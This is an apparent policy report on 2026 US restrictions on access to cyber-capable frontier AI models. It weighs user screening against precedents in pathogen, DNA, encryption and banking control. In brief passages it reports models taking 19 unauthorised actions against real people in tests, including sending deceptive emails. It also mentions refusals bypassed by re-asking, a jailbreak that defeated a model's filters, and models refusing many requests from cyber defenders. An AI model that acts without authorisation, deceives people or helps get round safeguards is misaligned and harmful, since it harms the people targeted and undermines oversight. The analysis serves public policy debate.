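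Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put these models' lag in cyber ability at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best of them. Across all kinds of ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May, so the size of the lag depends on the test and the date. Z.ai's own comparison is more favorable to GLM-5.3, which came behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench among the models the company tested, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

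These models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. The models are also cheap to use. One long test, a simulated attack on a company's network, cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The same test is also a reason not to treat the models as interchangeable. It has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would probably be harder. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

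Attackers may already be using open software in this way. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But an agent is software that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model, so the report alone doesn't establish whether the attack used an open or a closed model.

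RUSI argues that the debate about access pays too much attention to closed models, because an operator's skill and the software built around a model can matter as much as the model itself. It accepts that closed models still had the advantage in the most difficult kinds of exploitation. But a professional team could get a lot out of an older or weaker model, so the attackers officials fear most may be among those least affected when a developer refuses them access.

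### A million applicants

Even a very accurate check refuses far more honest people than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to use a model and 100 of them intend to misuse it. A check that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else would refuse 90 attackers and 9,999 honest people. These numbers are invented, and no developer has published error rates to use instead.

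The check stops 90 attackers and lets 10 through. It also refuses 1% of the 999,900 legitimate applicants, or 9,999 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 applicants refused are attackers.

Suppose half of the 90 malicious applicants caught can do the same damage with another model. The check has prevented only 45 people from doing harm, and it still refuses 9,999 honest ones. In general, the check stops *M* × *c* × (1 − *s*) attackers, where *M* is the number of malicious applicants, *c* is the share that the check catches, and *s* is the share of those caught who can switch to an equally useful model. *s* rises as open-weight models improve, and the developer cannot lower it by checking people more carefully.

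| Who has to apply | Share of caught attackers who can switch | Attackers really stopped | Legitimate users refused | Legitimate users refused for each attacker really stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people | None | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| 1,000,000 people | Half | 45 | 9,999 | 222 |
| 10,000 people | Half | 45 | 99 | About 2 |

The last row assumes that the developer opens the model to everyone but blocks its most dangerous functions, and screens only the 10,000 people who ask for those. The same 100 attackers apply, because they want the dangerous functions. The check is no more accurate than before, but it now refuses about 2 legitimate users for each attacker it really stops, instead of 222. This lower ratio is the best argument for the tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and against screening everyone who wants access to a new model. Tiers only work if the filters on the open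 version hold, and the June order followed a report that Fable 5's filters had failed.

The example probably overstates the benefit of screening by treating all attackers as equally easy to catch, when the 10 who get through are likely to include the best-funded and most patient. It also understates the benefit by assuming that attackers lose nothing when they switch models. Someone who has to use a model from six months ago may take longer, or fail against a well-defended target.

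The ratio alone doesn't determine whether screening is worthwhile, because mistaken refusals and attacks vary in how much harm they do. A wrongly refused programmer may lose some convenience and use a slightly older model, while a wrongly refused security team may leave a hospital's systems untested. If one of the 45 attackers would have shut down a power grid, most people would probably accept thousands of mistaken refusals to prevent it.

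### Thirteen days' head start

A limited preview can also help defenders even if it catches no attackers. The developer first gives the model to the people who maintain important software. They use it to find flaws, then write and release fixes, which users install. By the time attackers get the same model, there should be fewer flaws left for it to find.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has had the most impressive results. After it got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla got this head start because Anthropic chose to hold back the model, before the government had asked any developer to do so.

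OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, long enough for Mozilla to fix about 180 bugs at its April pace. But few organisations have Mozilla's staff, and OpenAI did not say whether any of its roughly 20 customers maintained software that others depend on. A customer that searched for bugs only in its own private systems would not have protected anyone outside the preview.

A fix also has to reach users after it is written. A hospital has to wait for its supplier to release an update, check that the update won't disrupt its equipment, and then install it. Mozilla's figures cover the writing of fixes but don't measure how long users took to install them.

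The delay between publishing a fix and installing it has become more dangerous, because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Researchers at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from 8 of them. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, it produced 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits with their safeguards turned off, though fewer.

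An attacker doesn't need an approved account to turn published security fixes into attacks. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before the update reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required a single click from the victim. If a preview leads to hundreds of new fixes, attackers can study those too, and users who are slow to update could be in more danger for a while.

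Thirteen days is very short by comparison. Mozilla needed a month to fix its 423 bugs. Glasswing's first members had 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Fable 5 still came with filters on its cyber abilities. The lag in open-weight models, which AISI describes as preparation time, gives defenders months, provided they can use the best closed models in the meantime. Screening that keeps a small software company waiting also uses up some of its preparation time.

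It may be unfair to judge the GPT-5.6 preview mainly as a head start, because OpenAI presented it as a period of testing and coordination. That is a more realistic use of 13 days than repairing software worldwide. A preview meant as a head start would need to go to customers who maintain widely used software, and last long enough for developers to write fixes and users to install them.

RUSI worries that attention to frontier models distracts from basic security, such as proper authentication, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. A hospital can improve all of these without access to GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5, and these measures also help against an attacker running GLM-5.3 on rented computers.

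## How has user screening worked for pathogens, DNA, encryption and banking?

Long before frontier models existed, governments had to decide who could use dangerous or sensitive technology. In the United States, the FBI checks everyone who wants to work with anthrax or Ebola virus, DNA manufacturers check their customers, and banks check theirs. In the 1990s officials also controlled exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover it. Some of these schemes have run for decades, so there is more evidence about their refusals, delays and appeals than about those in AI screening.

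| Field | Who decides | What gets someone refused | What a refused person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | A federal agency, after an FBI check | Mainly grounds listed in federal law | Appeal within 180 days |
| Synthetic DNA | The supplier | A worrying order or customer | Try another supplier |
| Encryption exports in the 1990s | Licensing officials | The officials' own judgement | Sue on constitutional grounds |
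| Bank accounts | The bank | A failed identity check, or too much apparent risk | Try another bank |
| Cloud computing (proposed in 2024) | The cloud company | A foreign customer's failure to prove their identity | Nothing yet, as the rule is only a proposal |

### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and white supremacist ties, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law prohibited this. The supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris faxed it false information on a fake letterhead and gave his home address as the laboratory's. According to Stephen Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015), the supplier approved the account and shipped the vials. It became suspicious only when Harris phoned again to complain about the wait and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment.

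The supplier's document check had failed, and Harris's later actions exposed him. Congress passed a law the next year, but the resulting rules covered only laboratories that sent or received listed pathogens, not those that simply held them. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, and the list it received was probably incomplete. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 closed that gap and created today's checks on individuals.

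The Federal Select Agent Program, named after the "select agents" on the government's list, checks laboratories and people separately. A laboratory has to describe its work, name everyone who will have access and pass an inspection. It also decides which of its staff have a legitimate need for access. Each of them then sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, whose analysts search criminal, immigration, mental health and national security records, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). They look for grounds that federal law lists, including:

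- a conviction or indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- unlawful presence in the United States;
- illegal drug use;
- a past commitment to a mental institution;
- citizenship of a country that the US designates as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person has a green card;
- reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture makes the final decision on who may handle dangerous pathogens. Foreigners can qualify if they are in the country on a valid visa, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. China is not on the terrorism list, so a Chinese citizen with a work visa can apply to handle Ebola virus. By contrast, the order of 12 June barred even Canadians from using Fable 5.

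In 2003 the Defense Department asked the FBI to exempt from screening 400 of its own people who already had security clearances. The FBI and the other agencies involved refused because the law didn't allow it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) describes the request. It also found that, before the law, about 80% of commercial and research-institute laboratories had run background checks on staff with access to these pathogens, but fewer than 20% of state and university laboratories had.

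The inspectors found that the FBI usually finished a check in 45 days or less. At the start, in 2003, every laboratory needed clearance at once. That year, 41% of applications were incomplete, lacking legible fingerprints, for example, and the number pending passed 5,800. The agencies eventually let people with complete applications keep working while they waited. Laboratories can wait much longer than individuals. Of the 15 new registrations that the Federal Select Agent Program reviewed in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, including two from 2019.

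The FBI refuses very few of the people it screens. By July 2024 it had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6%. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health record. None was refused for suspected terrorism or spying.

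A low refusal rate could mean that the check is too lax, or that laboratories weed out unsuitable people before the FBI sees them. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) concluded that the refusal rate can't show which is true, because nobody knows how many dangerous people apply. The check may also deter people who know they would fail it, and who therefore never appear in the figures.

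The council also explained why a more ambitious check could do harm, using the example of a fairly accurate lie-detector test given to 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees. If the examiners adjust it so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, eight of the spies pass.

The FBI avoids most of these false alarms by mainly checking recorded facts rather than predicting behaviour, so it is unlikely to spot a would-be attacker with a clean record. It can also miss a trusted employee who becomes dangerous later. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked for years at an Army laboratory, was responsible for the anthrax letters. Approvals now last no more than three years, and the FBI is automatically notified if an approved person is arrested.

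People who are refused can appeal. By 2009, 22 of 58 appeals had succeeded, but none of the four in 2024 did. A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the FBI made a mistake, since an applicant could also win by getting an old conviction expunged.

Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024 and nine losses, of which eight were record-keeping problems and one was later found. That is a good record, but it is hard to measure how much the program has prevented because there is no comparable group of unscreened laboratories. Morse also notes a debate about whether the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from isolating many of these pathogens from nature.

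The form takes about 90 minutes, by the government's estimate in the Federal Register, but the whole system is a much larger burden. Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that research on these pathogens cost roughly two to five times as much per published paper after the laws as before, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*. For anthrax, the average fell from 17 papers per $1 million of funding to 3, as reported in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

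The laws probably don't explain all of that fall. Biodefence funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and a field that suddenly gets much more money may spend it less efficiently for a while. The field published more overall after 2002. Laboratories also had to pay for physical security, inspections and record-keeping, so the FBI's check accounts for only part of the added cost.

### Synthetic DNA

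A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it. Somebody could use this service to get parts of a dangerous virus without using a registered laboratory. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes this as a gap in the select agent rules, which the paper says cover only whole genomes and not other sequences of concern.

DNA suppliers therefore do their own screening. They compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and try to establish whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This is much like combining a misuse classifier with user screening for an AI model. Both approaches check the user as well as the request because someone with a legitimate purpose may request something dangerous, as when a vaccine researcher needs a dangerous sequence.

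The US government first published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, as voluntary best practice, and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made buying from compliant suppliers a condition of federal funding for life sciences research (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Suppliers had to attest that they screened sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records (*White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*). The condition applied to recipients of federal money, so it gave the government little control over private buyers who paid for the DNA themselves.

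In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House to ask whether they had done so. Legis1 (2026) reported in July that the Congressional Research Service could not find out either. In September, 16 months after the order, the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, was still promising to update its website once a new framework was available. The AI trusted-partner programme also rests on an executive order, so a later president could leave it waiting for a replacement in the same way.

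Even while the 2024 framework was in force, it relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argued that this had left "dangerous gaps". ARI wanted outside assessors to audit suppliers and "red-team" them (pose as attackers) to test their screening of customers as well as sequences.

Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, made a narrower proposal for a research consortium. It would require federal grant recipients to buy from suppliers that had passed an independent test of their sequence screening by January 2026. That date has passed, and there is no sign of the framework that was supposed to contain the requirement.

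A supplier's attestation records only what the supplier says it does, so someone has to place test orders for dangerous sequences to measure how often they get through. It is also hard to tell how many honest customers DNA suppliers turn away, because the government doesn't publish a yearly count of refusals for them as it does for the Select Agent Program. An honest customer who is refused can usually try another supplier, but so can a dangerous one, which is one reason to require reports to the FBI.

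### Encryption

For much of the 1990s, exporting strong encryption from the United States generally required a government licence. The controls covered source code as well as finished products, and publishing code on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish and discuss an encryption program he had written. He sued, arguing that the government could not make him get a licence first.

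He had few other options. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that courts almost never reviewed agency decisions in this area, so claiming a violation of constitutional rights was about the only way to get a hearing. A challenger to the June order on Fable 5 would face much the same difficulty.

In December 1996 a federal judge ruled that the State Department's licensing rules were unconstitutional. But President Clinton had moved control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department a few weeks earlier (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997), so Bernstein had to challenge that department's rules too. He won again in August 1997. The judge then suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

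The appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, almost two and a half years after he won his challenge to the State Department's rules. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the encryption export rules required a licence before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The government asked for a rehearing and the court withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding on later courts.

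In January 2000 the US government relaxed most of its controls on encryption exports. Foreign companies were by then selling strong encryption, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from foreign buyers. The number of refused licences would understate the effect of such a system, because some programmers and companies would have given up without applying.

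### Banking

American banks must verify a customer's identity when they open an account, and then monitor how the customer uses it. They report large cash transactions automatically and file a suspicious activity report when something looks criminal. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN (2026) also publishes advisories and trend analyses on the threats banks should look for.

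In banking, private companies apply the state's criteria to their own customers, which is rung 3 of the ladder. This kind of screening can cover most of a country's population.

Screening in banking also generates millions of reports a year. In fiscal year 2024, financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports, or about 12,870 a day, and 20.5 million reports of cash transactions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Suspicious activity reports rose to 4.8 million the following year, according to OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* (2026).

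Investigators use suspicious activity reports. About 15.4% of active FBI investigations in fiscal 2023 had a link to such reports, according to RegReport's *In ’23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money-laundering reports linked to 15%* (2024). But a link could be anything from a tip that opened the case to a record that an agent looked up later. RegReport also said that 21,927 reports were involved in work on terrorism, organised crime, drugs and corruption. Banks now file more than 200 times that number every year. Many of the rest probably never help anyone, though an old report may become important years later.

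Banks have good reason to file too many suspicious activity reports, because they are much more likely to be punished for missing a criminal than for reporting an innocent customer. FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025 listed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties. In October 2025 regulators issued guidance intended to cut unnecessary reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to "ease regulatory burdens without undermining law enforcement efforts", as quoted in JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025).

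FinCEN put the savings from deregulation that year at $10 billion, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026). This is the agency's own figure for all its deregulation, so it doesn't measure what customer checks cost banks, but it suggests that the wider system is expensive.

A bank that fears penalties may also close an account because that is cheaper than investigating it. FinCEN's totals count reports, so they don't show how many honest customers lose their accounts this way. Those customers may never learn the reason, because the law forbids banks from telling customers that they have filed suspicious activity reports about them. Customers can complain or go to another bank, but they can't easily correct a mistake without knowing what it was.

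Banks can share their suspicions with one another more freely. Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, registered institutions may exchange information to identify money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN (2025) counted more than 6,100 registered institutions in fiscal 2024 and 48,223 suspicious activity reports that mentioned this sharing, about 1% of all reports filed. Only 62 of the reports that mentioned sharing concerned terrorism. Even so, sharing makes it harder for a criminal to move from one bank to another.

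### The plan to identify foreign cloud customers

The US government has considered extending bank-style checks to computing. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power, according to BIS. Three years later, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of any foreign person who opened or kept an account. The proposal also covered the companies' foreign resellers (Akin, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

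The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report to the department if they knew that a foreign customer's work could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate (Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*).

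The department has apparently never finalised the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, listed it as proposed, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. The identity checks have firmer support because they come from an order Trump issued in 2021.

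The rule would probably not have saved Fable 5 even if it had been in force in June 2026. It applied to companies that rent out computing power, and many of Anthropic's users had no account with such a company. A cloud company would have known which of its customers were foreign, but not which of an American customer's employees were foreign.

The proposal could have helped with open-weight models. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 still needs powerful computers to run it, and may rent them. An identity check by the cloud company would at least record who rented them. The check would not affect anyone who owns suitable computers or rents them from a foreign company outside the rule.

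### How far the comparisons hold

The Select Agent Program is a poor model for screening everyone who uses a frontier model, because it covers so few people. At the end of 2024 it had 8,902 approved individuals, while Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. In late 2003 the FBI's nine-person screening team could complete about 500 checks a month. At that rate, the FBI would need about 1,500 people to check a million applicants in a year. Automation would reduce that number, but people would still have to review the difficult cases.

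The program is a much better model for a small group such as Anthropic's Specialized Access customers, whom the US government already helps to review. Officials could adopt its written grounds for refusal, fixed expiry dates and right of appeal. The program also weakens the case for keeping screening criteria secret. Its grounds have been public for more than 20 years, and publishing them doesn't help an applicant hide a conviction from the FBI. Officials could publish the rules and still keep secret the intelligence they use to apply them.

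Some of these grounds for denying access would work poorly for AI models. A conviction or past drug use is weak evidence of whether someone would use a model to attack a hospital, and a professional spy is unlikely to have either on record.

A laboratory can't recall a stolen vial of bacteria, and the thief can grow more, so the main check has to happen before anyone gets access. A developer, by contrast, can watch how customers use a hosted model and close an account in seconds, so its initial screening can be less strict. Anthropic used monitoring to catch the spies who used Claude in 2025. But closing an account doesn't take back the exploit code or training data that a user has already collected. If the model's weights leak, the developer can't recall them or stop others from copying them, much as a laboratory can't with a stolen vial.

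DNA screening is closer to AI screening, because the supplier can examine both the customer and each request. The clearest lesson is to test the screeners. OpenAI or Anthropic could hire outsiders to apply for restricted access using fake companies and invented clients, then publish how many gained access. They could also have genuine small firms apply, to check for wrongful refusals.

Screening DNA orders differs from screening AI users in timing and subject matter. A DNA supplier can hold an order for days while somebody phones the customer, but people expect a model to answer in seconds. The supplier can also compare an order with known dangerous sequences. There is no equivalent list for hacking, since defenders and attackers use the same exploits.

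The history of encryption suggests that controls lose their value once foreigners can get an equally good product elsewhere. Screening for modest cyber tasks may already have lost its value, since GLM-5.2 could do many of them in June. But a foreign encryption program only had to be strong enough to protect its users' data, while an attacker may need the best model for the hardest targets. Access controls on frontier models can therefore still delay such attacks by some months, even if open-weight models eventually catch up.

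Bernstein's legal argument fits AI only partly. He wanted to publish code he had written, so he most resembles a developer who wants to release a model's weights. A hospital that wants to use someone else's model has a weaker claim to free speech. The complaint about unlimited discretion applies more widely, because officials chose the organisations on the Mythos 5 list without publishing any criteria.

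AI developers could share information about users with each other, as banks do. Without this sharing, a user whom Anthropic bans for distillation or hacking can apply to OpenAI the next day. But a chatbot conversation can reveal far more than a bank transfer, so sharing would raise harder questions of privacy law.

Banking also suggests that if the government punishes developers for every attacker they admit but never for an honest user they refuse, developers will refuse too many people. They will be most tempted to refuse customers who bring in little money and take a long time to check, such as the ten-person security firm in Ohio.

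## Who is left out, and what does that do to competition?

In June and July 2026, most people went without a new model for two or three weeks but could keep using an older one. Some foreign cybersecurity defenders waited much longer. Hard evidence of lasting damage is scarce, partly because most restrictions were short and partly because a security team can't easily tell which flaws a better model would have found.

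| Who | What they couldn't use | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 14 days for Mythos 5, 18 for Fable 5 |
| Fable 5's customers, American and foreign | Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July |
| The European Union | Mythos | Offered in early June, lost days later, still in talks on 1 July |
| Large British banks | Mythos | Expected in April, still waiting in mid-July |
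| Everyone outside OpenAI's preview | GPT-5.6 | Up to 13 days |

### What users lost

Anthropic's foreign employees lost both models just as the company was building a new filter for Fable 5. Their American colleagues could presumably keep using the models, because Anthropic could tell who was foreign from the right-to-work checks that employers must make. It is not publicly known how many employees lost access or what work they had to drop.

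The shutdown also affected the National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos and was impressed by it, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. The same article reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job its engineers thought would otherwise take more than two months.

Legion LegalTech, whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, made the most detailed claim of harm in its lawsuit. It told the court that each day without Fable 5 sidelined its engineers and eroded its ability to survive, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It also argued that the competitive ground a company loses during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", The Next Web (2026) reported.

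These claims are probably somewhat overstated. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, so Legion can't have relied on it for long unless Legion had tested it before launch. Anthropic kept all its other models running. Legion's rivals also lost Fable 5, so Legion could fall behind only those that used another developer's models or had built less around Fable 5.

The total shutdown probably hurt Legion less than the order itself would have. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, a rival with an all-American team would have kept Fable 5 while Legion's Canadians lost access.

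Legion dropped the suit in July, after Anthropic restored access, so no court tested its claims. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), argued that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". That argument is more convincing than the claim that 19 days without a new model endangered Legion.

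The loss was different with GPT-5.6, because the public had never had access to it. OpenAI left it out of ChatGPT during the preview, so academics and independent researchers with ordinary subscriptions could not use it. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI agreed to the government's request because it considered this the best path to a wide release within weeks.

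OpenAI sells those tools, so it has a commercial reason to object. How much cyber defenders lost depends on what they already had. Since May, OpenAI had been giving vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a less restricted model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said it was roughly level with Mythos. Those defenders went up to 13 days without an improvement on a tool that was already very good.

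Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing many requests from cyber defenders without special access. An earlier public release of GPT-5.6 would not have fixed this longer-lasting problem.

Documented cases of the June measures stopping an academic project are hard to find. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) focuses more on foreign AI safety institutes, arguing that shutting them out weakens the evidence governments need in a shared crisis.

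In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that any lockout of the institute was brief. It found that the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the tests, such as sending deceptive emails (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Such findings support Chatham House's view that foreign institutes should have access.

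### Allies wait for Mythos

Chatham House reported that the European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, and that the export order ended the offer days later. On 1 July, after the controls had ended, a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to "intensifying" the talks. He said the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

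British banks waited longer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic's UK head said on 16 April that financial institutions there would get Mythos within a week. In late May, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said they still didn't have it. According to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*, he said Anthropic was willing to provide access, but it had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration".

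Seers reported on 14 July, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, that big British lenders still had no date for getting access to Mythos. Anthropic had by then begun supplying the model to organisations outside the United States, but only a handful of banks in Britain had it, and most of those were the local operations of American lenders.

The June order explains only part of this delay. When Lutnick signed it, the banks had already waited about seven weeks past the date Anthropic had given. If Bailey was right about the cause, the longest documented wait came mostly from informal talks between a company and officials, with no published decision a bank could challenge.

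None of these accounts describes a break-in that Mythos would have prevented. The risk may still be real, and it isn't only British. In July, Bailey called on the US to cooperate more closely, arguing that "no country can seal itself off" when the systems cross borders. An American bank that has fixed its software still exchanges payments with British banks that may not have fixed theirs.

Other governments want a say in the rules as well as access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set common standards instead of "having something that gets imposed". Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a trusted-partner scheme for selected countries. Chatham House expected the scheme to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

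### A lead for the chosen customers

Banking is the clearest example of early access dividing direct competitors. JPMorgan got Mythos in April. British lenders were competing at home against American banks that had a better tool for finding flaws in their own systems. A bank can lose many customers after a serious breach, though having fewer hidden flaws doesn't usually win it new ones.

A general-purpose model such as GPT-5.6 offers a more direct commercial advantage, because customers can use it to build products. Even if a company can finish two months' work in a day, as in Stripe's example, its lead over a rival that gets the model 13 days later is about 13 days, because the rival can then do the same work just as quickly. That lead could decide who wins a contract or launches a product first, but for most businesses it would probably make little lasting difference.

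Companies with early access keep their lead longer when access stays closed to others. Mythos 5 became available again in June to more than 100 American institutions, but to no one abroad. A security company among those institutions could spend months learning to use the model and selling services based on it, while competitors without access could do neither.

The effects on competition described here are inferred from incentives, because no outsider has measured what the chosen customers gained. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that OpenAI did not disclose the names of its roughly 20 partners or what types of organisation they were. Without that information, outsiders can't compare the partners with their competitors.

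### Uneven delays for developers

Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using, while OpenAI had to postpone a release. The order in which the restrictions ended then favoured Anthropic, whose Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, eight days before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became generally available. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. It is unclear whether that delayed the model's release.

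Companies sometimes delay models themselves. In August, OpenAI postponed its Astra model after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, Axios reported. A company's staff can at least anticipate a delay based on its own test results. RUSI argues that without a common standard, each developer has to bargain with the government alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage.

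RUSI thinks a developer can benefit from being close to the government. Giving officials early access may help the developer win public contracts and keep competitors out, so developers could have a commercial reason to accept a process they dislike.

Rasser objects that the June shutdown began with "a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary". Amazon develops its own AI models, but as an investor in Anthropic it stood to lose from a shutdown, and there is no good evidence that it reported the jailbreak to hurt Anthropic. But Rasser's objection doesn't depend on Amazon's motive. Officials acted within a day and published no independent check of the report, so a less friendly rival could try to get a competitor's model shut down the same way.

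Smaller laboratories have a different complaint, that they may not know the rules at all. Accounts differ on who attended the White House meeting on 4 August. Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Two days later, a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both could be true if the smaller companies joined for only part of the day, or were small only by comparison with Microsoft. Either way, a laboratory that wasn't invited could not look up the framework afterwards, because it was unpublished.

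The framework leaves out open-weight models, and companies that make them disagree about whether this helps them. Some told Nolan that it removes an obstacle for developers trying to catch up. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

In his proposal, Rasser argues that American security reviews could help developers sell abroad. He points to FedRAMP, a standard security approval that made it easier for federal agencies to buy cloud services. If government review becomes a selling point, a laboratory that can't get reviewed will lose sales, however good its model is. For now, exclusion from review probably helps small open-weight developers more than it hurts them, since they can release a model whenever they like and no official approval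 exists yet.

Large developers can also handle the work more easily. A laboratory with 40 employees could hardly station experts in Washington, as OpenAI did, or promise the government whole research teams, as Anthropic did.

### Do buyers turn to Chinese or national models?

Critics of the June order expected it to help China. Niels Provos, who led security teams at Google and Stripe, said the order encouraged companies worldwide to use cheaper Chinese open-weight models, Politis reported. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group predicted that companies and governments would explore models from outside the US until officials explained their criteria (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

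Sudden restrictions could plausibly push buyers toward open-weight models. Anthropic's customers had no warning, so they couldn't plan around the restriction. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, contrasted this with semiconductor controls, which generally set out the restrictions in advance. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running its copy whatever the US government decides.

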